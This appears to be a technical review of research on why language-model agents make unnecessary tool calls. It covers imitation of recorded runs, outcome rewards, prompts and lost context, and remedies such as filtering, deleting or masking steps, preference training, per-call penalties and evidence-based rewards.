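Contrary to Zeng and colleagues' result, Hu and colleagues found in *PRIOR* that calls nearly disappeared during outcome-only reinforcement learning in the student trained on the runs with the most calls. Their equation reconciles the two results because it predicts that calls become more common only if runs with a call succeed more often than runs without one.

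Solving that equation for a single question gives the share of runs with a call at the end of training:

$$I_{\text{end}} = \frac{I_0 C_0}{I_0 C_0 + (1-I_0)D_0}$$

Suppose that at the start of training, half of the runs contain a call ($I_0 = 0.5$), and that these runs succeed 60% of the time ($C_0 = 0.6$) and the others 20% ($D_0 = 0.2$). Then 75% of the successful runs contain a call. If the two success rates are swapped, only 25% do. The same reward can therefore make calls more common in one setting and less common in another. Python helps a small model with competition mathematics, while most of the image-tool calls in *PRIOR* seem to have reduced accuracy.

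A real model can change more than this formula predicts. For the *PRIOR* student whose calls nearly disappeared, the formula predicts a final share of about 28% from the starting averages, but the actual share was about 5%. One likely reason is that training on one question also changes what the model does on others. A habit can therefore spread to questions where it is useless, or disappear from questions where it would help.

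Other experiments also find that tool use can rise or fall as accuracy improves. In *Learning to Use Tools* (2026), reinforcement learning raised calls from below one to about one per run on an arithmetic puzzle, while accuracy improved. In *Diversity Over Frequency* (2026), the tool use of image agents fell towards zero as accuracy improved. Adding a bonus for calling tools instead raised the share of runs with a call from about 20% to 100%, but accuracy improved only modestly. *What Does Vision Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Really Learn?* (2026) reports that outcome-only training reduced the harm from calls more reliably than it taught models to use calls to correct errors.

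A model trained with rewards for tool use can also keep making unnecessary calls after those rewards stop. *Visual Reasoning through Tool-supervised Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares models in a final training stage that rewarded only accuracy. A model with no earlier tool rewards made about one call per sample, while a model that had received them made three to five. Someone who examined only the final stage could easily mistake these calls for ones copied from recorded runs.

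Training can also discourage calls because of the way it distributes credit within a run. A common method gives every token in a run credit according to the final answer, positive if it is right and negative if it is wrong. *When Credit Turns Against Tools* (2026) derives the total credit for the tokens that form tool calls:

$$C_{\text{tool}} = \frac{M\sigma}{N}\left(\bar m^{+} - \bar m^{-}\right)$$

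$M$ is the number of turns, $N$ the number of tokens and $\sigma$ the spread of the rewards. $\bar m^{+}$ and $\bar m^{-}$ are the average numbers of tool-call tokens per turn in correct and incorrect runs. If correct runs average 30 and incorrect runs 50, the total is negative, even if most runs are correct. Agents often retry after a failed call, which adds calls to runs that end in failure. A call that worked also receives negative credit if the agent makes a mistake later.

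In the paper's experiment with Qwen2.5-3B, the rate of tool use stayed roughly stable while the share of calls that ran successfully fell. The negative credit may have reduced the quality of the calls more than their number.

To distinguish reward from imitation, a researcher can count how often the base model makes the call, then count again after SFT and after reinforcement learning. Training a copy of the base model with reinforcement learning alone would show whether the reward can produce the call without any recorded runs.

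### Instructions in the prompt

Mini-SWE-Agent's default prompt includes "Test edge cases to ensure your fix is robust," so an agent that writes tests for every issue may be following that instruction. But in Chen and colleagues' study, with the same prompt, MiniMax M2 wrote test files on 98.6% of issues and GPT-5.2 almost never did. The instruction therefore can't fully explain the test writing, though models may differ in how strictly they follow it.

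When Chen and colleagues removed the sentence and prohibited new test files, Kimi K2 Thinking still wrote them on 30% of issues and DeepSeek v3.2 Reasoner on 15%. Calls that persist despite a prohibition probably come from training, through either imitation or reward. The original sentence may have caused the calls that stopped, or the prohibition may have suppressed a habit. Deleting the sentence without adding a prohibition would distinguish these explanations.

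Prompts can suppress tool calls whatever their cause, including useful ones. When Sun and colleagues described tools as expensive and asked for sparing use, six models made an average of 0.55 fewer calls per easy task and 0.35 fewer per hard task. Asking them to use tools only if necessary reduced calls by 0.06 per task. A drop in calls after a prompt change is therefore weak evidence that the earlier prompt caused them.

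### Missing feedback and lost context

Some repeated calls retrieve information the agent lacks. Across 300 coding issues, Hu and colleagues at Purdue found 56 repeated reads directly before or after an edit in Claude Code, whose edit tool returns the updated code. In Mini-SWE-Agent, where an edit may produce no output, they found between 274 and 374, depending on the model. Mini-SWE-Agent's models also often printed a file without line numbers and then had to read part of it again to get the numbers.

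These two scaffolds differ in many ways, so changing one tool within a scaffold is a better test. Hu and colleagues gave Claude Code CodeGraph, a tool that finds code by its structure. Repeated reads fell by 84% on one set of issues and 76% on another, although the model and its training were the same. With CodeGraph, the main agent stopped sending helper agents to search, so it no longer had to reread code that they had only summarised. Most of Claude Code's repeats therefore depended on how the scaffold passed on information. In Mini-SWE-Agent, repeated reads increased in four of six comparisons, so the effect of a new tool depends on how agents use it.

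An agent may also repeat a call because the scaffold has deleted the result. Vallecillos-Ruiz and colleagues deleted tool results at random, so any systematic difference in how often agents fetched deleted and retained results again comes from the deletion. Agents fetched deleted file contents again 1.5 to 5 times as often as retained ones. When Trae agent lost a quarter of its tool results after a two-turn delay, it fetched 28% of the deleted file contents again, compared with 9% of the retained ones. Many of the repeated fetches of deleted contents were probably necessary.

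Even with nothing deleted from the context, 19 of every 100 file reads in Mini-SWE-agent repeated earlier content, compared with 9 in Trae agent. Both agents used the same model, so differences in training can't explain the gap. Mini-SWE-agent has only a shell, while Trae agent has a file viewer and an editor. The remaining repeats in Trae agent could still come from a habit learned in training, from its tools or from an overly long context.

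In a long context, a model may have trouble using an earlier result even though it is still present. In the Purdue study, 52% of MiniMax-M3's repeated reads came at least ten steps after the original, compared with 11% in Claude Code. MiniMax-M3 also had the longest runs, at 78 steps on average, so it had more opportunities for distant repeats. A researcher could test this explanation by copying the earlier result to the end of the context just before the agent reads the file again. An agent that had lost track of the text would no longer need to reread it, but one with a fixed habit would probably still reread it.

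### Changing one part at a time

The table lists the result expected if each cause acted alone. Changes to the prompt or the tools can take effect immediately, while changes to the records or the reward require retraining from the same starting model. Leaving out the outcome-only stage is the most informative way to test the reward. Penalizing each call is less informative because it would reduce calls from almost any cause.

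Causes can also combine. If the prompt in use and the training records both contain the same instruction to run tests, the student may learn to run tests only when it sees that instruction. Removing the instruction from the prompt would then reduce the calls, and so would removing the test runs from the records. To detect this, a researcher has to make each change separately and then both together.

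| Cause of the calls | Delete the instruction that suggests them | Return complete results and keep them in view | Remove the needless calls from the records | Leave out the outcome-only stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copied habit | Little change | Little change | Calls fall | Calls remain |
| Misjudged knowledge | Little change | Little change, unless the feedback also shows the model how often it is right unaided | Little change | Little change |
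| Outcome-only reward | Little change | Little change | Fewer calls at first, but they return if runs with them succeed more often | Calls fall |
| Prompt | Calls fall at once | Little change | Little change while the instruction remains | Little change |
| Missing feedback or lost context | Little change | Calls fall at once | Little change, because the agent still lacks the information | Little change |

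## Repairing the training records

A developer who suspects that an agent copied its useless calls can change the recorded runs before training the next agent on them. The work usually goes through these choices:

1. Drop a run if it failed, got caught in a loop, or took much longer than another successful run of the same task.
2. Delete a step if nothing later in the run uses its result.
3. Mask a step, which leaves it in the text but takes it out of the loss, if later steps respond to it.
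4. Rewrite a run if it no longer makes sense without its useless steps, or if too few good runs remain.
5. Add runs in which the agent makes no call, if the records never show it leaving an available tool alone.

The added runs are the repair for a student that copied useful calls but makes them where they aren't needed.

### Dropping whole runs

Simple programs can find many of the bad runs. *Iris* (2026), AllSpark's report on its search agents, describes filters that keep a run only if its answer is correct and that reject consecutive identical calls. To catch other loops, a program compresses the run's text in short stretches. Repetitive text shrinks far more than ordinary prose, so a very high compression ratio indicates a loop.

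*BrowserForge* (2026) reports that a web agent completed 24.0% of test tasks when trained on raw runs, and 31.0% when trained after a rule-based filter and a model judge had removed bad runs. The raw runs included failed and incomplete ones, so the gain does not measure the effect of useless calls.

Filters can also push a student towards more calls. *Iris* discards runs with fewer than a set number of tool calls because their questions are probably too easy. This makes the training harder but also removes the runs in which the teacher searched once and stopped.

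Limiting run length across the whole dataset removes mostly hard tasks. *InfoAgent* advises mixing short and long runs. Comparing runs of the same question also avoids this problem. In later training rounds, *Iris* keeps the shortest successful run for each question that the agent solves at most half the time. It also requires a minimum number of calls, to exclude lucky guesses.

Dropping runs is an impractical way to remove a habit that appears in most of them. In the earlier example, a developer would have to drop 83% of the successful runs to remove the useless test reruns.

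### Deleting steps that nothing later uses

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Dependency-Aware Trajectory Refinement for Efficient Multi-Turn Agent Fine-Tuning*, delete a tool call when no later step depends on its result. They divide each run into rounds, each consisting of one call, the reasoning before it and the result after it. GPT-5.4 reads the whole run and links a round to a later one only if the later round uses a specific fact, name, number or address from the earlier one. Remarking that the last search was unhelpful doesn't count as a use, and neither does checking a fact the agent has already established.

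A program then deletes every round without an outgoing arrow, except the question and the final answer. Each deletion can leave an earlier round without an outgoing arrow, so the program repeats this until it finds no more rounds to delete.

In one run, the question is who founded SAGE Publishing and who set up its first office in London. The agent searches for the founder and finds Sara Miller McCune. It then searches for the London office and gets the same text. Next it opens a history of the company, which dates the London office to 1971, and answers. No later step uses the result of the second search, so the program deletes that round.

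For comparison, Chen and colleagues had a model judge decide directly whether to keep or remove each middle round. A separate check blocked removals that would leave names in the final answer without a source. They trained the same 30-billion-parameter model on each version of 6,196 runs and tested it on 1,101 questions about images. The call counts below are approximate, calculated from the published message counts on the basis that each run has one message for the question, two for each call and one for the answer.

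| Training records | Average accuracy | Calls per question | Tokens per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw runs | 48.35% | 11.0 | 20,940 |
| Rounds removed by the judge | 44.32% | 12.7 | 19,540 |
| Unused rounds deleted | 50.04% | 7.0 | 14,657 |
| Unused rounds deleted, parallel rounds merged and their reasoning rewritten | 48.10% | 6.2 | 10,977 |

Deleting unused rounds reduced calls by more than a third. Accuracy rose by 1.7 points, but with this number of questions the gain could be due to chance. Chen and colleagues also tested four checkpoints (saved stages of training) of the student trained on the shortened runs, but only one each for the raw runs and the judge. At the other three checkpoints, the student scored between 45.1% and 47.9%. It is safest to conclude that accuracy stayed about the same.

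The drop in calls is surprisingly large given that the program shortened only 986 of the 6,196 runs. Loops may explain part of it, because an agent that got stuck could continue for 128 rounds. If about three runs in 100 no longer got stuck, the average would fall by four calls. On the question set where runs were shortest, calls fell only from about 5.3 to 4.5. The untrained model made about 20 calls per question, largely because of loops, so here even training on the raw records reduced the number of calls.

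The student trained on the judge's version made more tool calls than the one trained on the raw runs and was no more accurate than the untrained model, which scored 44.68%. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the judge removing rounds whose facts the run still relied on, which led the student to invent sources. The judge also shortened 4,446 runs, more than four times as many as the dependency method, so the poor results could come from removing the wrong rounds or from removing too many.

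The arrows are still a model's estimates. When two other models drew them, the resulting selections of rounds to keep matched GPT-5.4's with F1 scores of 0.865 and 0.727, where 1 is a perfect match.

The method also deletes detours, such as the second SAGE search, although student models can learn from them how to recover. A developer who wants to remove only superfluous calls should also require that the agent already had the information when it made the call.

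### Cutting off the end of a run

A developer can also delete the part of a run after the work stopped improving. *AgentCPM-Report* (2026) tests this on an agent that searches, drafts a report and then decides whether to expand a section or stop. Its developers forced the teacher model to keep expanding, scored every draft, cut each run at the best one and changed the next action to "stop".

Students trained on the cut runs scored 46.73 on a test of 100 research tasks, compared with 45.80 for students trained on the same runs uncut. Only the cutting differed, so this is a direct test of its effect, but the gain is small. The uncut runs were also longer than the teacher's normal runs, so cutting normal runs could help even less.

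Training on the cut runs may have taught the student to stop too soon. It made an average of 4.4 expansions per report, while in a later version of the agent, quality kept rising until about nine. Reinforcement learning then raised the average to 8.6 expansions and the score to 50.11. *AgentCPM-Report* gives no expansion count for the student trained on the uncut runs, so the early stopping may have another cause.

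### Masking steps from the loss

In the SFT loss given earlier, masking sets $m_j$ to 0 for the tokens of the unwanted step.

Take the calendar repair again, with a useless second test run before the submission.

| Step | Recorded action | After deletion | After masking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Read the week calculation | Student learns to produce it | Student learns to produce it |
| 2 | Correct the first day of the week | Student learns to produce it | Student learns to produce it |
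| 3 | Run the tests, which pass | Student learns to produce it | Student learns to produce it |
| 4 | Run the same tests again, which pass | Not in the text | In the text, but the student doesn't learn to produce it |
| 5 | Submit | Student learns to submit after one passing test run | Student learns to submit after two passing test runs |

Let $h$ be everything up to the first passing result, and $r$ the second test run with its result. The last two steps then contribute these terms to the loss:

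$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{raw run:}\quad & -\log \pi_\theta(\text{rerun} \mid h) - \log \pi_\theta(\text{submit} \mid h, r)\\
\text{deletion:}\quad & -\log \pi_\theta(\text{submit} \mid h)\\
\text{masking:}\quad & -\log \pi_\theta(\text{submit} \mid h, r)
\end{aligned}
$$

Deleting the rerun trains the student to submit as soon as the tests pass. Masking it only stops training the student to rerun them, so after the tests first pass, the student falls back on its earlier habits or on what it learned from other runs. If the base model already reran passing tests, masking would do little to stop it.

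Deletion is therefore the better repair for an exact repeat like this one. Masking is better when later steps depend on the unwanted one. If the agent makes a wrong edit, sees a test fail and corrects the edit, deleting the wrong edit would leave the correction in the record without the mistake it fixes.

In *Step Rejection Fine-Tuning*, Slinko, Zavidnyi and colleagues (2026) recover useful steps from failed coding runs. They had Claude 4 Sonnet label each step in 5,000 failed runs as good, harmful or unnecessary. They then masked the harmful steps so that training ignored them, and kept the good and unnecessary steps along with every step of 5,000 successful runs.

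| Training runs | Issues solved on SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|
| 5,000 successful | 30.9% |
| 5,000 successful and 5,000 failed, no masks | 28.5% |
| 5,000 successful and 5,000 failed, harmful steps masked in the failed runs | 32.2% |
| 5,000 successful and 5,000 failed, harmful steps masked in all runs | 29.4% |

The masks made failed runs worth including. But this method does not remove unnecessary calls, because the student still trains on the steps labelled unnecessary. A developer could mask those steps too, but the labels are inaccurate. On 444 steps that people had also labelled, the labelling model found only 22% of the steps that people considered unnecessary, and people agreed with only 25% of its "unnecessary" labels.

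Masking steps in the successful runs as well lowered the result from 32.2% to 29.4%. Mistaken labels may explain the drop, since about 40% of the steps that the model labeled harmful were not harmful according to the human labels. In a successful run, a mistaken mask removes a step that was probably worth imitating.

*Iris* masks redundant searches in successful search runs, as well as calls to tools that don't exist and actions that contradict the agent's reasoning. Its developers first had a judge criticise a sample of runs freely, then turned the recurring faults into a set of rules. The judge is given each turn along with its neighbours, the question and the correct answer, and decides whether to mask it. It can mask at most 10% of the turns in a run.

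The limit protects reasonable exploration from an overly strict judge, but it leaves most of the unnecessary calls in a run that has many of them. In a run of 30 turns with ten useless searches, seven would remain as training targets. *Iris* doesn't compare training with and without the masks, so their effect on the number of searches is unknown.

Another AllSpark report, *ROSS* (2026), provides the best test of masking itself. It reuses a model's own earlier runs to train two students on identical examples. One student's loss covered everything the model had written, while the other's was masked to cover only passages that a judge had found useful. The average score over six benchmarks was 58.40% before training, 58.49% without masks and 62.20% with them. The benchmarks were single-turn problems in mathematics, programming and instruction following, so the result supports selective training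 in general but does not show any particular effect on tool calls.

Masking only errors doesn't seem to save money. In *From Patches to Trajectories*, the average coding run cost about 93 cents, and masking the steps that led to tool errors changed that by at most three cents in either direction.

### Rewriting runs to be short and well grounded

Rewriting flawed responses can keep training data that masking would discard. *AgenticRoboRL* (2026) trained a robot planner on a teacher's responses, some of which relied on memory that the student would not have. Masking those responses left 27,110 turns and gave a success rate of 55.2%. Rewriting them, and keeping the versions that a judge accepted, left 40,047 turns and gave 64.6%. When the number of training updates was about the same, rewriting still gave a higher success rate, at 60.2%.

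*From Patches to Trajectories* builds new coding runs using the developer's fix, called the reference patch. The procedure has to balance gathering evidence before each decision with keeping runs short, because gathering evidence tends to make them longer.

A model works backwards from the reference patch and lists what a programmer would have to establish before writing it. For the calendar bug, the list would include facts, such as which file calculates the week and which day the documentation specifies, and products, such as a script that reproduces the fault, a diagnosis and a plan. A second model removes any item that nobody could find without knowing the patch. The remaining items form a graph that shows which items must come before others.

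The teacher then solves the issue without seeing the patch or the graph. At each stage it produces several possible continuations of ten steps. The procedure may change one step in a continuation so that it uncovers an item that is ready for discovery. Each continuation $s$ gets an effectiveness score $E(s)$ for the new items it establishes, and a step scores zero if it establishes an item before its prerequisites. The procedure then chooses

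$$s^* = \arg\min_s \text{length}(s) \quad \text{subject to} \quad E(s) \ge \eta$$

where $\eta$ is the minimum acceptable score. Suppose the minimum is 0.5 and the candidates score 0.9 with 3,000 tokens, 0.7 with 2,000 and 0.2 with 800. The procedure takes the one with 2,000 tokens. It adds the first half of that continuation to the run and repeats the process from there, and it keeps the finished run only if the patch passes the tests.

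The results for a 32-billion-parameter student with one of the two teachers were as follows.

| Training records | Solved on SWE-bench Verified | Cost per issue |
|---|---|---|
| Successful teacher runs | 39.6% | $0.92 |
| Successful teacher runs, with error steps masked | 40.6% | $0.95 |
| Constructed runs, same number as the successful teacher runs | 42.4% | $0.85 |
| All constructed runs | 50.4% | $0.78 |

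Most of the gain in solved issues came from having more runs. The teachers had failed on 65% to 70% of the training issues, and the construction recovered many of these issues. But the equal-sized set already lowered the cost by 7 cents, so the content of the runs mattered too.

With the other teacher, the repair also reduced repeated file views, those that returned only lines the agent had already viewed, from 6.7% to 4.7% of all views in the records. On new issues, the student trained on the constructed runs repeated views 19.5% less often than the student trained on the successful teacher runs. Both students had the same base model and scaffold, so this is good evidence that the records influence rereading. But the constructed runs differed in many other ways, so removing the rereads may not have caused the whole drop.

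Choosing the shortest acceptable continuation had a modest effect of its own. When the procedure instead chose at random among equally effective continuations, the constructed runs grew from 72.5 to 77.8 steps, and the student solved 48.8% of 500 issues rather than 50.4%, a difference that could be chance.

### Cleaned records that teach guessing

Removing tool calls from a recorded run can make the agent appear to act on information it had not yet gathered. If an editor deletes the search that led to a file, the agent appears to open the right file without looking for it. A model trained on this run can't learn how the agent found the file, so it may learn to guess.

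In the SAGE run, for example, the program deletes the second search, but the agent's next thought still begins, "The previous result added nothing new," even though the previous result is now the one that named the founder. In the version with merged rounds, the reasoning reads more smoothly, but the agent opens a specific history file on the company's website in the same turn as its first search, before it has seen any results.

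*From Patches to Trajectories* measures the harm from such gaps. Its procedure normally rejects a changed step if it mentions a file, function or other name that hasn't appeared in earlier results, and a judge checks that the reasoning follows from those results. Without these checks, the 32-billion-parameter student solved 43.2% of issues instead of 50.4%, and a smaller student lost 8.2 points. The loss cancels most of the benefit of the constructed runs.

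Students also learn to refer to material they don't have. Liu, He and colleagues (2026), in *Context-Grounded Skill Internalization for Vision-Language Agents*, let models attempt tasks with a written guide, then removed the guide from the records and trained the same models on their own successful runs. In tests without the guide, 12.2% to 46.0% of runs mentioned guidance that the agent had not been given.

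Telling the teacher not to mention the guide made the problem worse. In one set of tasks, the share of successful runs that referred to missing text rose from 38.9% to 51.9%, partly because the teacher began to mention the instruction itself. Masking the sentences that contained these references instead reduced them in the students by 72.5% to 94.6%, without lowering the students' success rate.

These false references did not make the agents fail. When tested without the guide, students trained on records with it removed completed 3.8 to 8.0 percentage points more tasks than students trained on records that included it. Students can absorb a guide that applies to every task more easily than the location of one particular bug, which is probably why ungrounded steps did much more damage in the coding runs.

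The objection therefore applies strongly to edits that use a reference answer and to deletions that remove the only source of a fact. It applies only weakly to deleting an exact repeat, since the first result remains in the run. After any deletion, a program can check that every file, name and address in the later calls still appears in the task or in an earlier result. If one is missing, the developer can restore the deleted step and mask it. The developer also needs to rewrite or mask any reasoning that refers to missing material.

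### Adding runs in which no call is made

Qian and colleagues, who measured tool overuse on mathematics problems, also built training data to reduce it. They chose questions that combine parts a model handles well with parts it handles badly, such as simple sums with difficult calculations, or stable facts with recent news. GPT-4o divided each question into steps and marked which ones needed a tool. It then worked through the steps, adding a sentence to each that explained why the model's own knowledge was enough or why it needed a tool. In the mathematics data, 87% of the steps used no tool.

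The table compares each model before and after training, with tools available in both cases. The share of solvable problems on which a model calls a tool is calculated as before, using the original model's accuracy without tools.

| Model | Problems | Calls per problem | Solvable problems with a call | Accuracy with tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | GSM8K | 2.53 → 0.76 | 80% → 46% | 83.2% → 83.4% |
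| Mistral-7B | GSM8K | 3.56 → 0.45 | 60% → 31% | 55.3% → 59.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | MATH | 1.93 → 0.88 | 67% → 66% | 51.0% → 54.8% |
| Mistral-7B | MATH | 3.90 → 0.60 | 72% → 45% | 13.3% → 22.8% |

On MATH, Llama made fewer than half as many calls but still used a tool on two thirds of the problems it could solve without one. It had learned to call once instead of several times, but not when to answer without a call. The reason may be that no training example showed a whole question answered without a call, since Qian and colleagues discarded every question whose steps all used tools or all used the model's own knowledge.

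Across five models and three kinds of task, tool use fell by 24% on average. In tasks where the agent had to ask the user about missing preferences, calls rose in four of the five models, which is what those tasks required. The study included no student trained on similar questions without the explanations, so it is unclear how much the explanations contributed.

Training examples without a tool call can also make a model too reluctant to call tools. Ross, Mahabaleshwarkar and Suhara (2025), in *When2Call*, report that pairing tools at random with unrelated requests had this effect on a 4-billion-parameter model. They then wrote harder examples. In some, the request was close to what the tool does, but the tool could not fulfil it. In others, the user had left out a detail the tool needed, and the right response was to ask for it.

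They used two examples with a call for every one without, the ratio that worked best in their experiments. Even so, when they added the harder examples to ordinary fine-tuning, the 4-billion-parameter model's score on requests that needed a call fell from 57.9% to 51.7%, while its score for making no call when no tool fitted rose from 41.1% to 67.5%. Training on pairs of better and worse responses gave a better balance, with 54.0% on requests that needed a call and 77.4% where no tool fitted. An 8-billion-parameter model trained on such pairs scored 62.5% on requests that needed a call, about the same as its original 62.2%.

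Ross and colleagues removed requests that a model could answer from memory, so when the agent makes no call in this data, it either asks a question or declines. These examples can teach an agent not to call an unsuitable tool, as in Kovalenko and Redchych's experiment, but none of them shows an agent skipping a suitable tool that it doesn't need.

Before training a student model on direct answers, a developer has to find out what the student knows. An example that teaches a large model to skip an unnecessary tool call may teach a small model to guess, because the small model may not know the answer. The developer can ask the student each question several times without tools and keep a direct answer as a training example only if the student is reliably right. Even then, total calls may not fall, as Sun and colleagues found with similar training.

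## Reducing calls after imitation: preferences, rewards and run-time controls

A developer can reduce an agent's unnecessary calls by training the model further or by adding run-time controls. Further training requires access to the model's parameters and a way to grade its runs. Some run-time controls require access to the model's internal state, which users of a commercial model normally don't have. Others need only a change to the prompt or scaffold.

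### Training on pairs of runs

SFT raises the probability of the recorded runs but doesn't directly lower that of a wasteful alternative. Preference training does both by comparing a better run with a worse one. Zeng and colleagues used it to reduce Python calls in mathematics. From 1,024 trials on the GSM8K training set, they selected pairs of runs on the same problem. The preferred run, $y^+$, reached the correct answer with at most one call, while the rejected run, $y^-$, made an excessive number. For a problem $x$, the loss is

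$$\ell = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^+ \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+ \mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^- \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^- \mid x)}\right]\right)$$

Here $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the model before this training, $\sigma$ is the logistic function and $\beta$, set to 0.05, controls how strongly the loss responds to the difference. The loss falls as training raises the probability of the run with fewer calls relative to that of the other run. Training took about six hours.

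| Model | Problems | Calls per problem | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | GSM8K | 2.2 → 1.6 | 86.1% → 89.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | AIME 2024 | 1.9 → 1.4 | 43.3% → 33.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | AIME 2025 | 1.2 → 1.5 | 26.7% → 33.3% |
| ReTool-32B | GSM8K | 2.5 → 0.5 | 87.3% → 94.2% |
| ReTool-32B | AIME 2024 | 3.1 → 1.2 | 50.0% → 53.3% |
| ReTool-32B | AIME 2025 | 3.1 → 2.5 | 36.7% → 43.3% |

Across all 1,379 problems, ReTool-32B made 82.8% fewer calls and its accuracy rose by 3 points. Qwen3-8B made 22.7% fewer calls and gained 1 point. These totals mostly reflect easy problems, because 1,319 of the problems come from GSM8K. On AIME 2025, where calls are more likely to help, ReTool-32B made only about a fifth fewer calls.

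Qwen3-8B lost 10 points on AIME 2024, though the test has only 30 problems, so this could be chance. The preferred run in every pair is the one with fewer calls, so the training has no example where an extra call was the right choice. A developer could add pairs from harder problems where the run with a call succeeds and the run without one fails.

### Charging for each call

Zeng and colleagues' other remedy is the penalty of 0.05 per call described earlier. A run with $k$ calls receives

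$$R = \begin{cases} 1 - 0.05k & \text{if the answer is correct}\\ -1 & \text{if it is wrong}\end{cases}$$

With at most 16 calls, even the most wasteful correct run scores 0.2, well above any wrong one. Suppose the model is right with probability $p$ after one call and $q$ without it. The average reward is $1.95p - 1$ with the call and $2q - 1$ without it, so the call pays when

$$p - q > 0.025p$$

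If the model is right 85% of the time after the call, the call has to add at least 2.1 percentage points of accuracy.

The penalty reduced calls by 66.7% in the 7-billion-parameter model discussed earlier. In a 32-billion-parameter model, it reduced calls by 60.7%, and accuracy rose by 0.9 points. The larger model's results on individual benchmarks imply slightly smaller changes, about 58% and 0.6 points. The smaller model's calls on GSM8K fell from 2.2 to 0.3 per problem with no loss of accuracy. On AIME 2024, its calls fell from 4.5 to 2.3 per problem, and accuracy fell from 40.0% to 35.8%.

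How much this reward reduces calls may depend on other training settings. In a separate test, the 7-billion-parameter model still made 4.7 calls per problem with this reward, compared with 5.1 under the outcome-only reward.

### How a flat penalty can reward skipping a needed call

Suppose an agent has to give the date of a court ruling, and its reward is 1 for a correct answer minus 0.2 for each call. In one run, it searches once, reads the ruling and gives the right date, which scores 0.8. In another, it gives the right date from memory, which scores 1, so training favours answering from memory.

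The second run was partly lucky. If the agent is right 70% of the time from memory and 85% after a search, the search is not superfluous. But the average reward is higher without it:

$$0.85 - 0.2 = 0.65 < 0.70$$

A penalty of 0.05 would preserve the search, with an average reward of 0.80. The penalty has to be smaller than the gain in accuracy, and that gain differs from call to call.

Penalising calls in wrong runs as well as correct ones can remove useful calls from hard questions, even when the penalty is tiny. A common training method scores each attempt by subtracting the average reward for a group of attempts at the same question and dividing by the group's standard deviation. Suppose a search raises the chance of success from 0 to 5%, and four of eight attempts search. All eight fail in about 81% of such groups. The only differences in reward then come from the penalty, and dividing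 by the standard deviation magnifies them. Even a penalty of 0.01 therefore strongly discourages searching, although the higher chance of success outweighs the penalty. Zeng and colleagues avoid this problem by penalising only the calls in correct runs.

### Why Metis separates accuracy from efficiency

In *Act Wisely*, Yan, Tong and colleagues (2026) present Metis, an image agent from Alibaba. They argue that combining accuracy and efficiency in one reward creates a dilemma that no choice of weight can resolve. Their training method, Hierarchical Decoupled Policy Optimization (HDPO), optimizes the two through separate channels and makes efficiency conditional so that it doesn't compete with accuracy.

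A group of eight attempts illustrates the problem with a combined reward. Four attempts are wrong and score 0. Two are correct with one call and two are correct with five, and each call in a correct run costs 0.01. After the usual scaling, the results are:

| Attempts | Combined reward | Scaled value |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, one call | 0.99 | +1.04 |
| Correct, five calls | 0.95 | +0.96 |
| Wrong | 0 | −1.00 |

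The difference in reward between one call and five is only 0.08, so training barely discourages the extra calls. A larger penalty would discourage them more but might also discourage needed calls.

In a simplified version of the separate approach, the efficiency channel compares only the four correct runs. Those with one call get +1 and those with five get −1. With a weight of 0.15, the gap is 0.30, nearly four times as large. Wrong runs get no credit for making few calls. The efficiency channel still scores a lucky guess higher than a correct answer that needed a search, so the accuracy channel has to be strong enough to keep the model making needed searches.

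Yan and colleagues tested four efficiency weights on five image benchmarks. Average accuracy was 75.4% with a weight of 0, 76.5% with 0.10, 77.7% with 0.15 and 75.8% with 0.20. The gain at 0.15 is probably somewhat exaggerated, because they used the same benchmarks to compare the weights and to measure the gain.

According to the project's code repository, tool calls fell from 98% to 2%. The drop shows that the agent no longer calls a tool every time, but it is weak evidence that the agent would call one when it needed to. In *PRIOR*, one student's calls fell to about 5% of questions without any reward for efficiency.

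### Rewarding calls for the evidence they provide

A reward can also depend on what each call contributes. In *Making Every Tool Call Count*, a teacher model first writes a path of necessary steps for each training question. Each step has a goal, a suitable tool and the information the agent must take from the result. The teacher bases these paths on the agent's own practice runs. For 62% of the questions, it cut a successful run down to its necessary steps, and for the rest it filled in what a failed run had missed.

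During reinforcement learning, a judge model compares the agent's calls with the path, which the agent never sees. For a path of $N$ steps, the reward is

$$R_{\text{path}} = \frac{0.7I + 0.3G - 0.3M - 0.1D}{N}$$

where $I$ is the number of required pieces of information that the agent extracted, $G$ the number of goals it pursued, $M$ the number of calls that match no goal and $D$ the number of repeated calls for the same goal. Half of this amount is added to the rewards for a correct answer and a valid format.

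In one example, the question was when the video game *Stray* came to the Nintendo Switch. An agent trained with the full reward found the date with its first search and answered, which gives $R_{\text{path}} = 1$. Another agent also found the date with its first search but searched eight more times before answering. If those eight searches count as repeats, its $R_{\text{path}}$ is 0.2.

Retrying a failed search can still be worthwhile under the repeat penalty. Another attempt reduces the reward by 0.1 and adds 0.7 if it finds the information, so it raises the expected reward when its chance of success is above one in seven.

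A judge model then labelled calls in 300 runs from each trained agent. With the full reward, 78.8% of calls were necessary and the agent used their results, compared with 60.2% without the repeat penalty. The penalty reduced repeated calls from 13.5% to 1.0% of all calls, and total calls from 2.35 to 1.59 per run. Unnecessary or unused calls therefore fell from about 0.94 to 0.34 per run. Calls that were both necessary and used also fell, from about 1.41 to 1.25 per run, so the penalty may have removed some useful ones.

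The agent made about half as many calls as a model trained only for correct answers (1.55 compared with 3.11), with almost the same average accuracy (69.7% and 69.6%). The two models trained on different sets of questions, so the reward may not explain the whole difference. When the reward covered only the pursuit of goals, with no credit for extracting information and no penalty for repeats, the agent made 5.36 calls per question. Its accuracy on search questions was 34.6%, compared with 59.4% under the full reward.

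Some of the final agent's calls still look avoidable. On HR-Bench 4K, a test that uses high-resolution images, it made 1.10 calls per question. Having access to tools changed 8.8% of its answers from wrong to right and 7.0% from right to wrong. Its training questions did not require the zoom tool, so it had little chance to learn when zooming was unnecessary.

#### Testing necessity against the model's own ability

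A path written by a teacher may include information that the agent already has. *AdaVDR* (Zhang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) tests for this while training an agent that researches questions about videos. If a series of calls finds a correct clue that has not yet earned credit, each call in the series can earn credit. The current model then tries to supply the same information without the call, and the call earns 1 if the model fails and 0.5 if it succeeds. An image search that identifies a person therefore earns half credit if the model could recognise the person from the video.

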